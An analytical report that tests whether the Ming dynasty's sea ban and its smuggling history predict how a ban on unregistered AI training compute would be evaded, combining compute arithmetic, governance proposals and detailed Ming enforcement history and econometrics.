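# The Ming sea ban and a ban on unregistered AI training compute: does the history of smuggling predict what would happen?

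## The two bans and the argument that connects them

The sea ban (*haijin*) was the Ming dynasty's prohibition of private overseas trade. Hongwu, the dynasty's founder, issued it in 1371, and it stayed in force until the court relaxed it in 1567, though officials neglected it for long periods. Trade continued under the ban, but much of it passed to smugglers. In the mid-sixteenth century, armed fleets with many former merchants aboard raided the Chinese coast.

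The other ban is hypothetical. Several groups of AI researchers have proposed that governments forbid large-scale AI training unless an authority knows about it and has approved it. A common objection is that the work would carry on elsewhere without oversight. Ming China looks like a long and well-documented case of that outcome, and the question is how far it applies to AI.

### The sea ban and the trade that stayed lawful

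According to *Human Trafficking and Piracy in Early Modern East Asia* (Zurndorfer 2023), the 1371 order banned private sea trade and forbade Chinese subjects to go to sea for any reason. The only foreign commerce that remained legal was tribute trade. A foreign court that acknowledged the Ming emperor sent him envoys and exotic products, and in return he gave the envoys gifts and permission to trade at a designated port. The port was Guangzhou for the countries of Southeast Asia, Quanzhou for the Ryukyu kingdom (the island chain between Taiwan and southern Japan), and Ningbo for Korea and Japan.

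Tribute missions involved a good deal of ordinary trade besides the exchange of gifts. Zurndorfer describes Ming officials buying goods at prices they set, and visiting merchants selling to Chinese merchants through government brokers who collected customs duties. Some Chinese merchants could therefore legally buy foreign goods, but they could not fit out ships to fetch the goods themselves, and the quantity on offer depended on how many missions the court would receive.

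Hongwu's immediate reason for the ban was piracy. In his reign the raiders, known as *wokou* ("Japanese pirates"), came mainly from Kyushu and the island of Tsushima. They stole grain and kidnapped coastal people to sell as slaves in Japan. By the sixteenth century most wokou were Chinese, but people still used the name. Zurndorfer lists other motives for Hongwu's ban: his fear of the surviving supporters of two coastal warlords, his contempt for commerce, and probably a wish to keep precious metals in the country while he introduced a paper currency.

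The arrangement had successes for some decades. Hongwu made Ryukyu a tributary state in the hope that raiders who used its harbour would find it more profitable to deliver sulphur and horses there than to plunder China, and the raids subsided. Later, as the court tired of paying for the missions, illegal trade grew along the southern coast. Piracy then rose sharply. *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China* (Kung and Ma, 2014) connects this rise with rigorous suppression of trade between 1550 and 1567.

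### Training runs and training compute

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that produces the model from data. The data are mostly text, split into words or fragments of words called tokens. The computer feeds tokens into the model, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

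Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. A simple rule gives a good estimate of the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a straightforward origin. To make a prediction, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameter costs about twice as much again, which adds four. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, the estimate is

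6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or about six trillion trillion operations. The rule ignores failed runs and preliminary experiments. Some models also use only part of their parameters for any one token, and for those only the active part counts.

A run of this size is realistic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. In late 2025, the paper counted both as close to the most capable models.

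Developers do this arithmetic on specialised chips, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs). Chips differ in speed, so analysts often measure a stock of them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and a well-run job might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about 18 days to perform the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the example. Sixteen H100s, which Scher and colleagues estimate cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 31 years.

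That difference is why some people think a ban on training might be enforceable. Large training runs take place in data centres, which supply thousands of chips with power, cooling and fast connections to one another. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may require 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and that a small number of factories make virtually all the high-end chips. Running a finished model may take only a few GPUs, so a ban on training has to stop the model before it is finished.

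Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prohibit the largest training runs and require approval for a range of smaller ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would restrict access to computing resources to prevent dangerously powerful training. Both plans depend on knowing where the chips are. Unregistered compute, meaning chips or training runs that nobody has reported to the responsible authority, poses the same problem for such a plan that unlicensed ships posed for the Ming customs.

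### The prediction in five premises

Stated in full, the argument from the Ming coast to AI runs as follows.

1. The Ming court declared the sea ban but enforced it weakly for most of its duration.
2. The ban caused the smuggling and the violence that followed.
3. Bans with enforcement gaps generally displace an activity more than they reduce it.
4. A ban on unregistered training compute would have gaps comparable to those on the Ming coast.
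5. No difference between the two cases breaks the inference.

Conclusion: under such a ban, frontier training would move to actors whom nobody monitors.

An enforcement gap is the difference between what a law forbids and what its enforcers can or will stop. Displacement occurs when a banned activity moves to another place, actor or method instead of ending. Premise 3 is a claim about proportions. If a hundred ships traded abroad before a ban, it implies that more than fifty would still do so afterwards, from other harbours or under other owners. The claim that some ships would still sail is much weaker, and it holds for almost every ban in history.

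The first two premises fit together less well than they seem to. Weak enforcement helps explain why smuggling lasted so long, but the surge of piracy that Kung and Ma studied came when enforcement was strict. Someone who accepts the comparison can reply that neglect let the illegal trade grow large and a late crackdown then made it violent. That explanation depends on a change in policy, so it would apply to AI only if governments tolerated hidden training for a long time before acting against it.

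The argument can also reach its conclusion in two ways. The first relies mainly on premise 3. If bans with gaps usually displace the activity they prohibit, and an AI ban would have gaps, the conclusion is at least likely. The Ming coast is then one example among many, so a historian who overturned premise 2 would weaken the argument only modestly. The second way infers directly from the Ming case to the AI case because they resemble each other. It depends less on premise 3 and almost entirely on premise 5, which is hard to establish because it denies that any difference between the cases matters. A single important difference would refute it. One candidate is that a smuggler with a tenth of the usual cargo still has something to sell, while a developer with a tenth of the chips waits ten times as long for the same model.

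On premise 4, even the people who want the option of a ban have doubts about how tight it would be. Scher and colleagues call verification practical because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Barnett, who co-wrote that proposal, has since warned that smuggled chips may leave no formal records to trace them by, and that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

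### Whether anyone has made this argument

No published author appears to have used Ming smuggling as evidence about hidden AI training. The closest comparison is *What Went Wrong in Medieval China* (2023), from Human Progress, a website that documents improvements in living standards. The article responded to a March 2023 open letter that called for a temporary pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It recounts the sea ban and the destruction of the fleet of Zheng He, the admiral who had led Ming voyages overseas, and concludes that a pause in AI could set the United States back by decades.

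According to Human Progress, the Ming state succeeded in suppressing seafaring and fell behind Europe as a result. In the displacement argument, the state failed to suppress it. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, since long-distance shipbuilding and navigation declined while smugglers prospered on shorter routes in the East and South China Seas. Still, anyone who uses both accounts to argue against a pause in AI has to explain whether a frontier training run is more like long-distance seafaring or short-distance smuggling.

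Other writers have made the displacement claim without citing the Ming. The essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, posted on an effective altruism forum, held that a pause would probably push work to places it didn't cover. A commenter replied that the essay assumed, without arguing the point, that international arms control was impossible, which is in effect a challenge to premise 4. In Linux Magazine's *Not Intelligent*, a columnist doubted that embargoes stop any country from getting the hardware it wants through smuggling or its partners. The article *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws on CoCom, the committee through which Western states coordinated their export controls during the Cold War. It reports that the Soviet Union got round the controls by smuggling, espionage and shipping goods through third countries, and it applies the lesson to current American controls on exports to China.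 The sea ban is a closer parallel to a government forbidding training at home, however, because it restrained the emperor's own subjects, while these export controls deny goods to a rival.

This report therefore assembles the five-premise argument in order to examine it. The parts are already in circulation, but none of these writers has endorsed the whole argument.

### What "predict" could mean

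People who say that history predicts something may mean a forecast, the most demanding sense of the word. A forecast would put a probability on a definite event, for example that within five years of a ban more than half of the world's frontier training would take place at sites unknown to any authority. Forecasters often begin with the outside view, which means collecting similar past cases and counting how often the outcome occurred. The Ming coast is only one case, and others are hard to collect. *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint* argues that technologies nobody deployed are hard to study, so people probably underestimate how often restraint has happened, and that this supports a slightly more optimistic view of future restraint. People may also underestimate how often bans were obeyed, because officials wrote to the throne about smuggling that alarmed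 them, but few records survive of merchants who gave up the sea for farming.

The Ming record could instead supply a list of mechanisms to watch for. Unlicensed traders at Guangzhou met foreign ships at offshore sites where the visitors paid no duty, and data centres in states outside an agreement might serve a similar purpose for AI. Many pirates of the 1550s and 1560s had been merchants and returned to trade after 1567, according to a summary of Kung and Ma's study by the Independent Institute, an American think tank. Their violence has no obvious counterpart in computing, except perhaps the theft of trained models. Premises 1 and 2 need to be roughly right for this use, but it matters little if premises 3 and 5 are false, because an analyst can check each mechanism separately against the facts about AI.

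A warning needs even less support, since the claim is only that a powerful state once declared a ban and got smuggling and coastal war, so a government contemplating another ban should not assume people will obey. Human Progress uses the Ming this way, as "a cautionary tale", though about a different danger. One true case is enough for a warning, but it doesn't show how likely the outcome is, and other histories point the opposite way. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, for instance, uses the long stall in American nuclear construction after the 1970s to argue that heavy regulation can stop one technology while the rest of society moves on.

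Even a sound forecast of displacement would not show whether the ban was worth having. A ban that stopped nine-tenths of frontier training and drove the rest into hiding might make the world safer or more dangerous, depending largely on who was running the hidden training.

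## How the sea ban was written, evaded and replaced by licences

The argument's first premise is that the Ming court declared the sea ban but enforced it weakly for most of its duration. Enforcement can be weak for several reasons. Officials may not know that anyone is breaking the law. They may know but lack the ships, men or jurisdiction to stop it. Or they may know and be able to stop it but be unwilling, because the offender pays them, frightens them or has their sympathy. More patrols can help with the first two problems but do little about the third. All three occurred on the Ming coast, and their relative importance changed as the court moved from toleration to a crackdown and then to licences.

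### What the law forbade

At its most severe, the ban made private overseas trade a capital crime and exposed the trader's family and neighbours to exile. Under the working rules, the penalty depended on the offence. *Boundaries and Beyond*, Ng's 2017 collection of essays on China's maritime south-east, lists these rules with some later amendments. Anyone who shipped out horses, iron, copper coins, silk or cotton received a hundred blows of heavy bamboo and lost the cargo and the vessel. The penalty was hanging for exporting weapons and beheading for trading with Japan. Anyone who built a large ship without permission and used it for forbidden trade was also beheaded, and the authorities banished the rest of the family to the frontier.

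Other rules dealt with people who never went to sea. A wealthy family that financed a voyage faced banishment. Neighbours who knew of hidden cargo and did not report it had to wear the cangue, a heavy wooden collar, for a month. An informer could claim 30 per cent of the value of the confiscated goods. The limit on ship size applied at first to vessels with three or more masts and later to those with two. It was probably the easiest rule to check, since a patrol could count masts in a harbour but could seldom prove where a ship had been.

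Hongwu also closed the three offices that received tribute ships, in 1373 by Ng's dating, although they later reopened. The government set up 74 coastal garrisons from Guangdong in the south to Shandong in the north, with a nominal strength of 110,000 men in the early fifteenth century. Hongwu included the trade restrictions in the written instructions he left to his descendants, which made it risky for an official to propose repeal. Officials who wanted more trade generally asked for an exception or left the rule alone.

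### Toleration, 1371 to the 1540s

The ban seems to have worked best in its first decades. The Yongle emperor (reigned 1402–1424) renewed the prohibition on building seagoing ships in 1404, shortly before he sent out Zheng He with the first of the state's own fleets. Zheng He's men destroyed a Chinese trading settlement at Palembang in Sumatra, on the ground that it harboured pirates. Ng judges that the throne controlled trade more tightly and effectively under Yongle than before, but only while the state was strong. The court uncovered few gangs of smugglers before the 1430s, which fits that judgement but could also mean that nobody was looking for them.

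The state voyages ended in the 1430s, and officials in the coastal provinces began asking for exceptions. In 1431 the government of Zhejiang asked the court to let coastal people fish. The emperor, who was planning another voyage, refused. In 1437 the court granted a similar request from the region around Nanjing. Coastal shipping became lawful in Fujian in 1452 and in Zhejiang in 1472.

None of these permissions covered a voyage abroad, but any crew making one could use them as an excuse for being at sea. When nobody could lawfully put to sea, a junk under sail was evidence of a crime. Once fishing boats and grain carriers were allowed out, a patrol had to find out where each one was going. A crew could load foreign goods from a ship anchored behind an island and bring them home hidden under the day's catch.

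The court reissued the ban in 1449, the year a rebel named Huang Xiaoyang besieged Guangzhou for months with more than 300 ships and the Mongols threatened the northern frontier. It did so again in 1459 and 1460, but local officials went on tolerating private trade. Ch'oe Pu, a Korean who survived a shipwreck on the Chinese coast later in the century, described merchants who travelled constantly to foreign countries and openly sold what they brought back.

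If a stranded foreigner could see the trade, the local garrison could too. Many of the posts responsible for trade rules were vacant. Military officers brokered deals, and officials or officers took part in most of the smuggling cases that the court punished between 1368 and 1529. That proportion may exaggerate their share of smuggling, because corrupt commanders, unlike fishermen, had rivals who would report them to Beijing. Still, the cases leave little doubt that the people who were supposed to enforce the ban often had a stake in breaking it.

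Others kept quiet out of fear. When coastguards in southern Fujian seized a ship that belonged to a powerful family, Ng writes, the family told the local authorities that the sailors were servants bringing grain and cloth from another province, and the authorities released the men and the cargo. Some families then brought false charges against the coastguards, many of whom died in jail. Small traders had no such protection. When officials needed to show some arrests, they detained peasants who rowed out to sell rice, pigs and poultry to foreign crews.

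Officials at Guangzhou tolerated overseas trade almost systematically. Tomé Pires, a Portuguese apothecary who gathered information in Malacca from 1512 and later led an embassy to China, reported that foreign ships anchored among the islands near the city and waited for valuers to assess their goods. The valuers collected 20 per cent on pepper, 50 per cent on certain woods and 10 per cent on other merchandise. Chinese who wanted to sail to Malacca or Siam needed a licence from the governors of Guangzhou, and Pires heard that nobody went because it cost so much. Yet eight to ten Chinese junks reached Malacca every year, and the port had a harbour master specifically for ships from China. Ng concludes that many captains bribed their way out or left secretly.

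The court kept changing its policy for the city. In 1509 it let officials there admit and tax some private trade. It reaffirmed the restrictions in 1515, relaxed them in 1517, restored them in 1521 and reopened the port in 1529, though not to the Portuguese. Officials who worried about security argued for closure. Others pointed out that duties paid for the local troops and that the palace wanted pepper and scented wood. In 1519 the Zhengde emperor's men found 3,000 cases of pepper when they confiscated the property of an official named Zhu Ning. Some officials in Guangdong received foreign goods in place of their monthly salaries, so strict enforcement would have cut their own pay.

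### The crackdown

The first serious trouble came from the legal trade. In 1523 two Japanese missions arrived at Ningbo, each claiming to be the true embassy. An agent of one mission bribed the eunuch who ran the trade office, and the eunuch's favouritism set off a fight. Some of the Japanese then plundered the district and killed the commander of the coastal forces. The court suspended Japanese missions and temporarily abolished the trade offices, but it did little about smuggling. For the next two decades it worried mainly about the northern frontier, and smugglers turned an island harbour near Ningbo into an international market.

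The harbour was Shuangyu, in the Zhoushan islands off Zhejiang. Nakajima (2017), in *The Fujianese Maritime Trade Network and the Toyotomi Regime’s Piracy Cessation Ordinances*, links its rise to the Iwami silver mine in Japan, where output grew steeply in the 1530s. From the 1540s many Chinese merchants defied the ban to fetch the silver from Kyushu and bring it into China through Shuangyu. Portuguese, Southeast Asian and Japanese ships traded there as well. The Portuguese adventurer Fernão Mendes Pinto described a town of more than 3,000 people, 1,200 of them Portuguese, with churches and two hospitals. Ng rejects these figures because most of the traders left when the monsoon changed and a Chinese contemporary put the number of Portuguese on the entire coast at five or six hundred. Even a much smaller place would have been hard to overlook, and an official wrote in 1548 that Chinese and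 foreigners had occupied the island for more than twenty years.

A quarrel over debts ended this tolerance. The Xie family, whose late head had been one of the emperor's chief ministers, did business with the smugglers. It forced down their prices, withheld payment and threatened to report them to the authorities. In the summer of 1547 the smugglers plundered the family's property, burned its houses and killed several people. Provincial officials had been avoiding any matter that crossed their boundaries, so the court created a single command over the coastal defences of Zhejiang and Fujian and gave it to Zhu Wan, who had served in Guangdong.

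Zhu toured southern Fujian that winter and compared the forces on the official lists with those he could find.

| Force | On the lists | Found by Zhu Wan |
|---|---|---|
| Ships at Tongshan | 20 | 1 |
| Ships in Xuanzhong Bay | 20 | 4 |
| Ships at Wuyu | 40 | 13 |
| Archers on the Zhangzhou coast | 950 | 376 |
| Archers in Quanzhou | 1,560 | 673 |

Zhu found only 18 of the 80 ships, and most of the 18 needed immediate repair. The garrison in the city of Zhangzhou had received no pay for three months, and the troops at Tongshan had received none for twenty. The officer in charge of fighting pirates could not tell Zhu how many soldiers and vessels he had. Zhu wanted more resources and wider powers, so he may have focused on the worst stations, but he gave names and numbers that his opponents could have checked. His inspection is the best evidence that the coastal forces often could not reach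 an offender even when they wanted to.

Zhu blamed the local gentry more than the shortage of ships. He told the court that the hardest criminals to remove were "robbers in disguise who belong to the gentry class". He accused Lin Xiyuan, a retired official and respected scholar, of building large vessels, claiming they were ferries, and using them to carry contraband. Lin replied that the Portuguese were well-behaved merchants who paid double the usual price for provisions and had helped the government against pirates. Ng does not try to settle whether Lin smuggled, but he shows how much influence Lin had. Ke Qiao, the official responsible for Fujian's coastal security, discussed the Portuguese with Lin and sent one of Lin's confidants to negotiate with them.

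Zhu ordered the destruction of private seagoing ships with two or more masts, revived a system in which households watched one another, and retrained the troops. In June 1548 he sent an officer named Lu Tang against Shuangyu. Government forces took the harbour, killing or capturing somewhere between 55 and a few hundred people. The raid closed the market but left most of its customers free. Shortly afterwards observers still counted more than a thousand boats around the island, many of which probably belonged to local suppliers, or to traders who had come up from the south on the summer monsoon without hearing the news.

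Some of Zhu's officers took bribes. Gaspar da Cruz, a Dominican friar who later met several of the Portuguese captured on this coast, wrote that a Chinese fleet blockaded Portuguese ships off southern Fujian in 1548 until its captains secretly sent word by night that the Portuguese should send presents if they wanted to trade. They did, and goods began to arrive. In March 1549 Lu Tang captured two Portuguese junks at Zoumaxi, near the Guangdong border. A month later, Zhu ordered the execution of 96 of the captives without waiting for the court's approval.

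The executions ended Zhu's career. An official inquiry found that the foreigners were traders who came every year, and that local officials had taken bribes from them and attacked them only when higher authorities were about to find out. It held Zhu and several subordinates responsible for killing prisoners without authority. He committed suicide in 1550, after his arrest had been ordered.

The traditional explanation is that coastal families, whose profits Zhu had threatened, brought him down. Two officials from Fujian had already persuaded the court to reduce his rank in 1548, and his patron at court, Xia Yan, had lost a factional struggle and been executed. Ng gives more weight to Zhu's disregard for legal procedure, and notes that the court expanded Zhu's authority over troops a month after it condemned Xia to death. In an older essay in the same book, however, Ng put more of the blame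 on court politics. The explanations are compatible, because the coastal families had strong reasons to want a case against Zhu and he gave them one when he executed the prisoners.

His fall did not change the law. In July 1549 the court ordered officials to hunt down more than a hundred people he had named as the smugglers' partners. New penal rules in 1550 prescribed death for anyone who built large ships and sold them to foreigners. In July 1550 the palace demanded almost 150,000 catties of scented wood, roughly 90 tonnes, and the emperor refused to accept less. The pressure at sea seems to have eased for a time, since the dynasty's official history describes the Portuguese sailing without fear after Zhu's death.

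By the early 1540s Wang Zhi was trading between China, Southeast Asia and Kyushu, and the first Portuguese to reach Japan travelled on his junks in 1543. He was one of the merchants who used Shuangyu. After its destruction, according to Nakajima, Chinese smugglers increasingly joined Japanese pirates, and Wang became their paramount leader. He lived in the Goto islands off western Kyushu, beyond the reach of Ming patrols, and directed attacks on the rich region around Hangzhou, Suzhou and Nanjing. The Ming court had asked the Japanese shogun for help against pirates in 1546, but he replied that Chinese outlaws were the cause and Japan was not responsible. Wang surrendered in 1557 after the authorities guaranteed his safety and he promised to help guard the coast, but they executed him.

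Raids along the whole coast peaked about 1555. Stronger defences then pacified Zhejiang and the lower Yangzi, and the raiders moved south. In southern Fujian the worst years came around 1560, when Ng's list of raids includes half a dozen or more places in a single year. The government's troops came mostly from other provinces, and villagers feared them as much as the pirates. In 1555 the residents of the walled town of Changtai fled because of a rumour that a battalion was coming. The raids followed the crackdown, but this does not prove that the crackdown caused them. Economists have examined the question with data on piracy.

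### Licences at Yuegang from 1567

Yuegang, a port on Zhangzhou Bay in southern Fujian, already lived off illegal trade. The seventeenth-century scholar Gu Yanwu wrote that in 1547 every household there was building seagoing ships. In 1557 Zhang Wei and 23 partners pooled their money for one large vessel. The next year they resisted an officer who tried to arrest them, and in 1561 they led a rebellion. After suppressing it, the government made the port the centre of a new county, Haicheng, to control the bay more closely. In 1567 Tu Zemin, the governor of Fujian, obtained the court's consent for Chinese merchants to sail abroad from there.

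Gu Yanwu later explained the reasoning behind such a policy. He thought an effective prohibition would be best, but if that was impossible, the state should manage the trade and take the profit. He considered a prohibition in name only the worst choice because it handed the profit to outlaws.

Nakajima explains how the licences worked. A captain applied at Haicheng for a licence to sail to a particular destination. The government limited the number of licences for each destination and issued no more than 50 a year in total. Some were for the "Eastern Ocean", from the Philippines to the Moluccas, and others for the "Western Ocean", from Indochina to Sumatra and Java. A captain could rent cargo space to other merchants, and when he came home he paid duty based on the type and weight of the goods. Visiting Japan and exporting military supplies remained forbidden, and captains could not spend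 the winter abroad because that would have given them time to visit Japan.

The limit soon became tight. Fewer than ten Chinese ships a year had reached the Philippines in the 1570s, but 48 arrived in 1588, when the quota for all destinations combined was still 50. The government raised the quota to 88 the next year, with 44 licences for each ocean. Only 16 of the Eastern Ocean licences were for Luzon, the island where Manila is, but Nakajima believes most of the Eastern Ocean ships went there. A captain who went to Manila on a licence for somewhere else was breaking a rule, but the authorities at least knew he had sailed and could tax him when he returned.

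Xu Fuyuan, who became governor of Fujian at the end of 1592, calculated that the troops stationed along the coast south of Zhangzhou cost 58,000 taels of silver (a tael was about 37 grams) and that taxes on trade supplied 20,000 taels of that. Officials had long taken private payments to ignore smuggling, but under the licences part of their military budget depended on captains declaring their cargoes.

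When Xu took office, the court had stopped all voyages from Haicheng to keep war materials and information from the Japanese, who had invaded Korea in 1592. Hundreds of ships lay idle. Xu reported that merchants were still reaching Japan with lead and saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder, by pretending they were going to buy rice in Guangdong, to fish or to trade in Taiwan. He also allowed merchants stranded abroad to return without punishment. Several of them came back with 24 vessels, and by Ng's account the measure brought in extra revenue equal to almost a third of the previous year's total.

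The court lifted the stoppage by the end of 1593, and Xu issued 17 new regulations. They raised the annual quota to 100 licences and focused on signs of a voyage to Japan that inspectors could check in port. Ships normally left for Japan on the summer winds, so Xu forbade officials to issue licences from the second month of the year and captains to sail from the third. Inspectors could also check returning cargoes. A ship from Southeast Asia would carry spices, or Spanish silver coins from Luzon, whereas a large quantity of Japanese silver indicated a voyage to Japan.

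Smuggling to Japan survived even so, though it seems to have declined for a decade or so after 1567, as many former smugglers took up the lawful trade with Southeast Asia and Portuguese ships from Macao supplied Nagasaki. In the 1580s high profits drew Fujianese merchants back to Kyushu. Porcelain from Zhangzhou makes up 20 to 30 per cent of the blue-and-white ware from these years found at Kyushu's major ports, although Portuguese and Dutch ships may have brought some of it. The Chinese residents of the Philippines, who numbered 11,000 or 12,000 in the later 1590s, could also trade with Japan beyond the reach of Ming officials. The records Nakajima uses are too scattered to allow a count of voyages, so nobody can say what share of the trade remained illegal.

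### The years in which enforcement was weak

Before 1547, the sea ban was poorly enforced mainly because governments were unwilling to enforce it. Zhu Wan destroyed a port that had operated for two decades within a year of receiving authority over both provinces, even though his fleet was in ruins. Earlier governments could presumably have done the same, but this reasoning applies only to a fixed harbour close to the coast. Once the traders had scattered and Wang Zhi was operating from Japan, the government's inability to reach them became a much larger part of the problem.

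Lack of information also mattered, but it affected the court more than officials on the coast. In 1554 Wang Bo, an official in charge of Guangdong's coast, agreed that the Portuguese could trade at Guangzhou if they posed as Siamese, whose king was a lawful tributary. Three years later the Portuguese founded a permanent settlement at Macao. Ng notes that local officials tacitly approved of it and that the court did not know. In such cases the court was uninformed because its own officials were unwilling to act.

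Premise 1 is therefore well supported for the years from about 1437, when the court first allowed fishing, to Zhu Wan's appointment in 1547, which make up 110 of the ban's 196 years, or 56 per cent. The evidence for the decades before 1437 is thin and points to tighter control. The premise is false for 1547 to 1549. The evidence for 1550 to 1567 is mixed. Kung and Ma treat those years as a period of rigorous suppression, which fits the harsher statutes and the military campaigns, but at the same time Guangdong's officials were sheltering the Portuguese and Yuegang's shipowners were still in business. After 1567 the premise applies only to the prohibition on trade with Japan.

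## Whether the ban caused the smuggling and the piracy

Premise 2 is that the ban caused the smuggling and the violence that followed. It combines three claims: the ban created smuggling, lax enforcement let it grow, and strict enforcement made it violent. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the great wave of raids came nearly two centuries after the ban began.

In one sense the ban created smuggling, because it made an existing trade illegal. Chinese merchants had sailed to Japan, Southeast Asia and India for centuries. By Kung and Ma's count, 12 of the 33 prefectures on the Ming coast (units of government between the province and the county) had a port for foreign trade before the dynasty began. But the ban does not explain why smuggling stayed fairly rare for two generations and then spread.

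### Why smuggling grew when it did

*The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings* (Siu 2023) attributes the timing to the end of the state's own trade. The Yongle emperor paid for Zheng He's fleets out of the tax treasuries and put palace eunuchs in charge of the goods they brought home. The regular officials had to find the money and saw almost none of the returns. While this arrangement lasted, the emperor had a strong reason to enforce the ban, since it protected his monopoly. *Maritime Exclusion Policy in Ming China and Chosŏn Korea, 1368-1450* (Siu 2022) argued from court debates that the early ban was strict and consistent, and that the court intended it partly to increase its revenue from trade.

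In 1435 an eight-year-old boy came to the throne, and the officials who governed in his name closed down the state's overseas trading business. They abolished the command for seagoing ships, broke up the vessels or rebuilt them as boats unfit for the deep sea, and sent the marines to work on river transport. They cancelled most official production of silk, porcelain and ironware. A foreign mission that had sent hundreds of people to the capital could now send fewer than a dozen. Lawful trade shrank, and private merchants moved into the market that the state had left. Siu presents this explanation as a correction to the historian Lin Renchuan, who saw the growth of private trade as a response to strict enforcement.

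The decisions that opened the market also removed much of the force that could have policed it. After 1435, merchants had more to gain from smuggling and less to fear. Siu's evidence is mostly court orders and smuggling cases, which do not show which change mattered more.

A Cambridge University Press chapter, *The Political Economy of the East Asian Maritime World in the Sixteenth Century* (2020), puts the revival almost a century later. By its account, overseas trade languished after the ban until the 1520s, when a boom in Japanese silver mining drew Chinese sailors to Japan. The Chinese used silver as money and wanted more than they could get. This suggests that the ban held reasonably well while people had little to gain by breaking it, and failed when the profits rose. In the 1580s, raw silk that cost 100 taels in the lower Yangzi region could sell for 500 in the Philippines, according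 to figures that Kung and Ma cite.

Siu and the Cambridge chapter can largely be reconciled by treating trade in the South China Sea and the East China Sea separately, as Nakajima does. Merchants around Zhangzhou Bay in southern Fujian expanded their smuggling to Southeast Asia from the middle of the fifteenth century, which agrees with Siu. The government further encouraged this smuggling in 1471, when it moved the office that handled trade with Ryukyu from Quanzhou to Fuzhou and so closed the lawful sea routes into southern Fujian. Trade with Japan stayed small for much longer, because Japan produced few goods for the Chinese market and Chinese merchants had little reason to break the law to go there. That changed with the silver boom, whose effects Nakajima dates to the 1530s. The Cambridge chapter therefore seems right about Japan but too sweeping about Southeast Asia, since Chinese junks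 were already reaching Malacca every year in the 1510s.

Weak enforcement made large-scale smuggling possible, but the difference between the two seas also indicates that weak enforcement alone did not cause it. From the 1430s to the 1520s, officials enforced the ban weakly in Zhejiang as well as in Fujian, yet few Chinese ships sailed to Japan. Once there was Japanese silver to trade for, the same weak enforcement allowed an illegal market to flourish at Shuangyu, within sight of the mainland. By the 1540s, according to sources that Kung and Ma cite, more than 130 groups of Chinese merchants were trading along the coast, some of them armed, and they or their partners used at least 14 major bases on the islands.

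### The comparison of 33 prefectures

Kung and Ma tested the claim that strict enforcement made the trade violent. They used the *Veritable Records*, the Ming court's chronicle, to count pirate attacks on 33 coastal prefectures from 1371 to 1640. They counted an attack whenever pirates used violence to get goods in a coastal town or city. This gave them 8,910 observations, one for each prefecture in each year. Nearly 90 per cent of them recorded no attacks.

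Before 1550 the whole coast suffered about one attack a year. From 1550 to 1567 it suffered more than 30 a year, and then the number fell back to its old level. Kung and Ma's average for the full period implies about 800 attacks in all, so roughly two-thirds of them happened in those 18 years.

A rise during a crackdown could have many causes, so the economists asked where the rise was steepest. If merchants took to raiding because they could no longer buy goods for export, they should have raided the places with the most to export. Silk was the product that foreigners and pirates wanted most. In 11 of the prefectures the government had set up a bureau to make silk for the palace and for officials, and it placed these bureaus in centres of local production. Kung and Ma treated the 11 as the prefectures with the greatest trade potential. They compared them with the other 22 before, during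 and after the years of strict enforcement, a method that economists call difference-in-differences. In simplified form, their equation is

attacks = *a* × (silk centre, from 1550 on) + *b* × (silk centre, from 1567 on) + prefecture effect + year effect + other factors

The prefecture effect accounts for anything permanent about a place, such as its geography. The year effect accounts for anything that affected the whole coast in the same year. *a* then measures the additional rise in the silk centres after 1550. The first term still applies after 1567, so *b* measures how much of that rise disappeared from then on.

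Kung and Ma estimated *a* at 1.308 and *b* at −1.307, so almost all of the effect measured by *a* disappeared. The plausible range for *a* is wide, from about 0.6 to 2.0, but excludes zero.

In their summary, Kung and Ma describe the rise in attacks as "1.3 times greater" in the prefectures more suitable for silk, but the 1.3 is a number of attacks per prefecture per year. Each of these silk centres suffered about 1.3 more attacks a year than it would have if its attacks had risen only as much as they did elsewhere. The ratio was larger than 1.3. If the whole coast suffered 30 attacks a year, a gap of 1.3 would mean about 1.8 attacks a year in each silk centre, nearly four times the 0.5 in each of the other prefectures.

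The estimate changes little when Kung and Ma use other measures, other records or a shorter period, and it grows when they use soil to predict where people made silk.

| Comparison | Additional attacks per prefecture per year, 1550–1567 | Change from 1567 |
|---|---|---|
| Silk centres, no other factors | 1.31 | −1.31 |
| Silk centres, allowing for other factors | 1.29 | −1.31 |
| The same, using a separate list of attacks | 1.49 | −1.51 |
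| The same, using only the years 1522–1572 | 1.35 | −1.41 |
| Prefectures with an old trading port | 1.40 | −1.42 |
| Silk centres as predicted from soil | 3.09 | −3.12 |

The other factors are famine, population density, naval garrisons and offshore islands. The historian Chen Maoheng compiled the separate list in 1934, largely from local histories. The shorter period starts with the accession of the emperor who ordered the crackdown, which deals with the objection that the 12 emperors who reigned before 1550 may have had different attitudes to trade.

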